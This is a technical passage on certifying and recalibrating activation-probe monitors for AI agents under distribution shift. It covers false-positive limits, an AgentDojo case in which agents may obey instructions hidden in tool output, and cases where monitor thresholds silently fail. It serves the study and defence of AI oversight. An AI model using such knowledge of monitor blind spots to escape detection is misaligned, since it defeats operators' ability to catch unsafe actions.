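All these calculations assume that the examples are independent. Gao (2026) shows in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* how much this matters for monitors of AI agents, since an agent may attempt the same task several times. If each safe attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the attempts are independent, ten attempts produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. If the attempts resemble each other, the figure may be much lower. Gao therefore treats all attempts at the same task as one example and uses the highest score among the safe attempts.

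Gao then asks how many negatives an operator needs to certify a threshold, meaning to be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is within a chosen limit. The strictest threshold the data can support is the highest score among the negatives. For a limit of 5%, this threshold is too low only if every sampled negative fell below the score that 5% of the negative population exceeds. For m independent negatives, the probability of that is 0.95^m, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. The same calculation gives 29 negatives for a limit of 10% and 299 for a limit of 1%.

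The certificate is valid only if the negatives in deployment come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. Measuring the false-positive rate on new data therefore tests the label-shift assumption for negatives. Gao did this for activation probes in four settings. The first uses the high-stakes data of McKenzie and colleagues. In the second, the probe predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. The third, AgentDojo, tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The fourth involves tasks in a web browser.

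If the distribution hasn't changed, the average probability that a new negative will score above the r-th highest of m scores is r/(m + 1). The table compares this probability with the rates Gao measured.

| Setting | Negatives used to set the threshold | Certified limit | Expected rate if nothing changed | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 69 | 5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| High-stakes | 69 | 10% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
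| Refusals | 372 | 5% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Refusals | 372 | 10% | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 10% | 5.0% | 18.7% |
| Browser tasks | 23 | None possible | – | – |

In the high-stakes setting, both rates stayed well below their limits. That alone is weak evidence that the negatives were unchanged, because a certified threshold includes a safety margin that lets the rate rise considerably before it reaches the limit. Comparing against the expected rates is more informative. The measured 2.0% is about one standard deviation below the expected 4.3%, so chance could easily explain the difference. The refusal results are also close to expected. About a fifth of the refusal test requests also appeared in the training data, but excluding them gives similar rates of 1.8% and 6.4%.

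The result was very different on AgentDojo, where the threshold certified for 10% flagged 14 of 75 negative cases. Gao calculates that, if the negatives had come from the same distribution, the probability of at least 14 flags would have been about 0.002. This calculation accounts for chance in both setting the threshold and testing it. Gao doesn't correct for comparing several monitors and limits, but even multiplying the probability by ten would leave it below 0.02.

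The user's tasks in the test differed from those used to set the threshold, which may explain the change. A monitor that used only visible text and other information from outside the model flagged 20% of the negatives at its own 10% threshold, so the problem was not specific to activations.

At the stricter AgentDojo threshold, the activation probe flagged none of the same 75 negatives. An operator who checked only that threshold would have found no sign of a shift, although the scores had changed enough that the probe flagged negatives at almost four times the expected rate at the looser threshold. Zero flags among 75 negatives is also compatible with a true flag rate of up to 4.8%.

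For the browser tasks, Gao had only 23 independent negatives, too few to certify even a 10% false-positive limit. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, so its false-positive rate of zero doesn't show whether the scores are stable.

The certificates don't cover positives, which were also scarce in AgentDojo. At the 10% threshold, the activation probe caught 20 of the 38 test cases with at least one unsafe attempt. The 95% confidence interval for its true-positive rate is 36% to 69%, so the test could detect only a large change from training.

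## Recalibrating when the assumption fails

If a probe's error rates change, the operator doesn't always have to train a new probe. If the scores still separate the classes, only the formula that turns them into probabilities needs to change. The table gives the smallest repair for each kind of failure.

| What changed | Sign in labelled deployment data | Smallest repair | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
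| Only the base rate | Same error rates | Prior correction | The new base rate |
| All scores moved by the same amount | Both error rates changed, AUROC the same | New constant | Labelled examples, including a few dozen positives |
| The classes became harder to separate | Lower AUROC | New slope and constant | Labelled examples of both classes across a range of scores |
| The mix of strata | Same error rates within each stratum | One base rate per stratum | Each example's stratum, and the base rate in each stratum |
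| The probe's signal disappeared or reversed | AUROC near or below 0.5 | New probe | New training examples of both classes |

Researchers who update medical risk models face a similar choice between keeping a model, changing its constant, changing its slope and constant, and refitting all its weights. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes a series of significance tests for choosing between these options. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed substantially more data. Refitting a probe on a few hundred labels is even riskier because a probe has thousands of weights.

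Estimating separate base rates, the repair for conditional probability shift, can take fewer labels than one might expect. In the earlier two-topic example, the base rate outside topic A was 0.22%. A random sample of 10,000 requests from outside topic A would contain about 22 attacks, which gives the constant a standard error of about 0.21. If the balanced probe assigns a request a 99% probability of being an attack, the corrected probability is 18%, and an error of one standard error in the constant would change it to 15% or 21%.

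Recalibration can't help if the probe gives attacks and harmless requests the same scores. McKenzie and colleagues suspect such a failure in their mental health data, where poor calibration came with a low AUROC and a low detection rate. They conclude that the probe hadn't robustly learned what counts as high-stakes in that data. Recalibrating with a negative slope can correct a reversed ranking, but the ranking could reverse again.

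### Refitting the slope and the constant

Let z be the log-odds that the balanced probe gives an example. The two repairs are:

new constant: deployment log-odds = z + b

new slope and constant: deployment log-odds = a·z + b

The second is Platt scaling. Prior correction is the special case in which a is 1 and b is the log-odds of the deployment base rate. The operator finds a and b by fitting a logistic regression to labelled deployment examples, with z as the only input. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* fits the constant alone by using the old score as an offset, an input whose weight stays fixed at 1.

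Suppose an operator has 40 attacks and 40 harmless requests from deployment, and z is −1, 1 or 3 for each of them.

| z | Probe's probability | Attacks | Harmless requests | Share that are attacks | New constant only | New slope and constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 7 | 19 | 27% | 12% | 27% |
| 1 | 73% | 14 | 14 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 19 | 7 | 73% | 88% | 73% |

The best constant on its own is −1, which makes the average prediction correct but leaves the probabilities too low at one end and too high at the other. The best pair is a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. For z = 3, this gives log-odds of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 1, or a probability of 73%.

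A likelihood-ratio test shows whether the extra parameter is justified. Twice the difference in log-likelihood between the two fits is 8.6. If the true slope were 1, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the operator has good reason to change the slope. But with 80 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the operator can tell that the signal has weakened but not precisely by how much.

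In a small sample, the scores may separate the classes perfectly, which makes the best slope infinite. Platt avoids this by replacing the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets. With 40 examples in each class, the targets are 41/42 and 1/42. In this example, they reduce the slope only from 0.50 to 0.47.

A straight line is exact if the scores in both classes are normal with the same variance, as in the earlier examples. Otherwise it is an approximation, which the operator can check by comparing predicted and observed shares in several score ranges, as the table does. With more labels, the operator can instead fit any curve that rises with the score.

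### Undoing the sampling

Half of the 80 labelled requests are attacks, so the fitted probabilities apply to a balanced population. Suppose the requests came from a log of 4,000, in which investigators found all 40 attacks, and the operator drew 40 of the other 3,960 at random. An attack was then 99 times as likely to enter the sample as a harmless request. As in a case-control study, this raises the constant by the logarithm of that ratio, so the operator has to subtract ln 99. The deployment constant is −0.5 − ln 99 = −5.095. For a request with z = 3, the three methods now give very different answers:

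| Method | Log-odds at z = 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prior correction | 3 − 4.595 | 17% |
| New constant only | 3 − 1 − 4.595 | 6.9% |
| New slope and constant | 1.5 − 0.5 − 4.595 | 2.7% |

The subtraction is correct only if an example's chance of being sampled depended on its label alone. If the investigators found only obvious attacks, which tend to score highly, the fitted slope will be too steep.

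An operator might instead choose requests by their score, labeling every request above some threshold and one in a hundred of the rest. The labeled set then contains far more attacks than a random sample of the same size, but the share of attacks at any given score doesn't change, so the constant needs no adjustment if the straight line fits. If the line doesn't fit, the operator can weight each example by the inverse of its chance of selection, here 1 or 100. The fit then reflects all the traffic, but the heavily weighted examples make it noisier.

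### When the model has changed but the traffic hasn't

Old labels may be enough to recalibrate a probe if the score distributions changed because the company updated the model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept linear probes and their thresholds fixed while replacing one public model with a later version. The thresholds were meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts, but across 18 main comparisons the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in another. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC, which measures only ranking, never changed by more than 0.0058, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

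In the first nine comparisons, setting a new threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. This needs no new labels, because updating the model doesn't change whether a stored prompt is harmless or an attack. An operator who has kept labelled examples of both classes can also run them through the new model and refit the slope and the constant, as long as those examples still resemble the traffic.

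Refitting the slope may well be necessary, because Shire and Kim needed changes in both the average and the spread of the scores to explain the new false-positive rates. They also describe constructed examples by Varshney, in which a new threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost when all the scores moved together, but less than half of that lost when the signal weakened.

Another repair converts the new model's activations into the form the old probe expects, using a map fitted on both models' activations for the same prompts. In Shire and Kim's tests, this preserved the AUROC. But with one of the two kinds of map they tried, the false-positive rate at the old threshold was always off by more than a factor of 1.5, so the operator would still have to recalibrate.

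### Calibration without deployment labels

If the traffic itself has changed, new labels are expensive, particularly for rare positives. Several methods promise to calibrate a classifier without them. *LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024) does this in three steps. It first estimates the new class shares from unlabelled data. It then divides the predictions into bands and estimates the share of positives in each:

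share positive in a band = (share of training-source examples that are positive and in the band) × (new base rate / old base rate) / (share of deployment examples in the band)

Finally, it chooses the temperature, the number that divides all the scores, that brings the predicted probabilities closest to these estimates.

The results are good when the assumption holds. The table shows calibration error on test data with equal class shares. The error is summed over the classes, multiplied by 100 and averaged over several models.

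| Dataset | Temperature fitted on labelled training-source data | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 28.5 | 5.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| iWildCam (photographs of wild animals) | 17.3 | 14.7 |

According to Popordanoska and colleagues, LaSCal requires that the inputs within each class have the same distribution in deployment as in training, and that every class in deployment also occur in the training data. The estimated class shares must be reliable, which they may not be for rare classes, and the method needs enough data, for instance about 4,000 examples. In a further test on reviews by new people and photographs from new places, LaSCal still did better than a temperature fitted on the training source, so some violations of the first condition do little harm.

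Others make the estimate useless. In the earlier example of security professionals whose harmless requests score like attacks, the true base rate is 1%, but the estimate from unlabelled traffic is 20.5%. With balanced training data, 40% of the training examples are positive and flagged, the ratio of base rates is 0.41, and the probe flags 20.4% of traffic. Applied to the flagged requests as one band, LaSCal's formula therefore estimates that 80% of them are attacks, when the true figure is 3.9%.

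A separate problem for balanced probes is that temperature scaling can't move an output of 50%, however rare positives become, because dividing log-odds of 0 by any temperature gives 0. An operator would also have to fit an additive constant, using the same estimates.

Stucchio, who built a fraud detector, relaxes the assumption for positives only. The method keeps the negatives' score distribution fixed, lets the positives' distribution change moderately, and estimates the base rate at the same time. In one simulation, it estimated a base rate of 2.25% when the true rate was 2.34%. But if the positives come to score exactly like the negatives, any base rate fits the data equally well. Stucchio doesn't consider the method ready for production and cannot clearly explain when it works.

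### Prediction sets and their guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a probability. For a harmful-request probe, the set might be "harmful", "harmless" or both. If the data used to set the thresholds come from the same population as the new examples, the set contains the true label at or above a chosen rate, such as 90%.

Versions of conformal prediction for label shift reweight the examples by the change in the base rate. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift*, simulated a shift in a numerical label. Coverage dropped from 90% to 83.9% without reweighting and stayed at 90% with it. But Choi assumes that the distribution of inputs given the label stays the same and that the size of the shift is known. The guarantee therefore still depends on the label-shift assumption, which an operator would want to avoid making.

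Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that, without deployment labels or an assumption that connects deployment to training, any rule that guarantees coverage for every class must make its prediction sets larger than necessary in some cases. They require the promised coverage for each class separately, so that good results on harmless requests can't hide missed attacks. A rule that always returns both labels meets this requirement but is useless.

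The argument compares two possible worlds with identical traffic. Suppose 2% of requests belong to a low-scoring group, and attacks outside that group make up another 1% of traffic. The low-scoring group is entirely harmless in the first world and consists entirely of attacks in the second, where it accounts for two thirds of all attacks. To include "harmful" in the sets for 90% of attacks in the second world, a rule must include it for at least 85% of the low-scoring group. Unlabelled traffic is the same in both worlds, however much is collected, so a rule that uses no labels must do the same in the first world, where every one of those warnings is unnecessary.

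Label shift assumes, before anyone examines deployment traffic, that the distribution of activations within each class stays the same. Under that assumption, the operator can set a separate threshold for each class on training-source data, and the thresholds will remain valid in deployment. Han and colleagues tested such thresholds on real shifts, with a coverage target of 90%. When the data shifted from clip art to photographs, the thresholds raised coverage of the worst class to 86%, from 19% with a single shared threshold. When the shift was to a different sensor for recognising human actions, coverage of the worst class was about 0.1%.

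An operator who has labels from deployment can recalibrate without making any assumption about the shift. For two classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, Han and colleagues' formula needs at least 42 labelled examples of each class to give any useful threshold. At a base rate of 1%, the operator would have to label about 4,200 random requests to find 42 positives. Precise thresholds need more labels, because halving the error takes about four times as many.

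### When the classes change only a little

Relaxed label shift lies between exact label shift and unrestricted shift. The base rate can change freely, but the distributions within each class change only a little. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested 13 methods that adapt a classifier using unlabelled data from the new setting. They used 14 datasets of images, text and tables in which the classes differ naturally between sources, such as hospitals. They then varied the class proportions in the test data, which gave 560 pairs of training and test sets, and trained more than 30,000 models.

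Many of the methods improved accuracy when the class shares stayed about the same, but most did worse than an unadapted classifier when the shares changed severely. It helped to balance the classes during training, using the model's predictions as labels for the new data, and to estimate the new class shares and reweight the final predictions accordingly. Together, these two additions often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the shares changed a lot, and made less than half a point of difference when they didn't.

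For text, the simplest approach worked best overall. It trains on the original data and only reweights the predictions, which is prior correction with an estimated base rate. The estimates came from methods that assume exact label shift, so the correction can be useful even when the assumption is slightly wrong. But Garg and colleagues measured accuracy and the error in the estimated class shares, not calibration, and a classifier can make more correct decisions while its probabilities are still far off.

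They left open the mathematical question of how the estimates behave when the assumption fails. There has since been some progress for prediction sets. Han and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Siahkali, Verma and Gupta that gives coverage guarantees when the change within each class is bounded. An operator still needs some reason to believe the bound holds, and unlabelled traffic alone can't provide one.

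### Whether a threshold is enough

Arguably, most operators don't need to recalibrate, because they need only a threshold, not a probability. They can set the threshold on real harmless requests, which are plentiful. This limits false positives well and requires no assumption about attacks. Gao's certificate for a 5% false-positive limit needs only 59 independent negatives.

However, the best threshold usually depends on the base rate. Stucchio gives the example of a disease that kills every untreated patient and a treatment that kills 5% of the people who receive it. Doctors should treat anyone whose probability of having the disease is above about 5.3%. When 1% of patients are ill, a patient with a score of 0.65 has that probability. In an outbreak that raises the share to 10%, the same score means nearly a 40% chance of being ill, so the threshold should be much lower.

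Precision at a fixed threshold also falls when positives become rarer, and a successful detector can make them rarer. Stucchio's fraud detector worked so well that many fraudsters gave up, and a larger share of the transactions it flagged were then honest.

If the positives have changed too, a threshold set on negatives also leaves the detection rate unknown. For example, if the threshold flags exactly 5% of harmless requests and 1% of requests are attacks, the share of attacks it flags is still unknown.

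| Attacks caught | Share of traffic flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.75% | 14% |
| 40% | 5.35% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 1% |

The number of flags hardly changes as the probe goes from catching most attacks to doing no better than chance. Resetting the threshold can also reduce detection, as it did when Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated on user traffic. Detection can be poor even when AUROC is high. One of Gao's secondary monitors for AI agents had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 test cases with an unsafe attempt.

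An operator can measure precision by labelling a sample of flagged requests. But precision times the share of requests flagged gives only the share of requests that are caught attacks. If that share is 0.8%, the probe may be catching 80% of attacks at a base rate of 1%, or 8% at a base rate of 10%. To tell these cases apart, the operator has to look for attacks among the requests the probe didn't flag.
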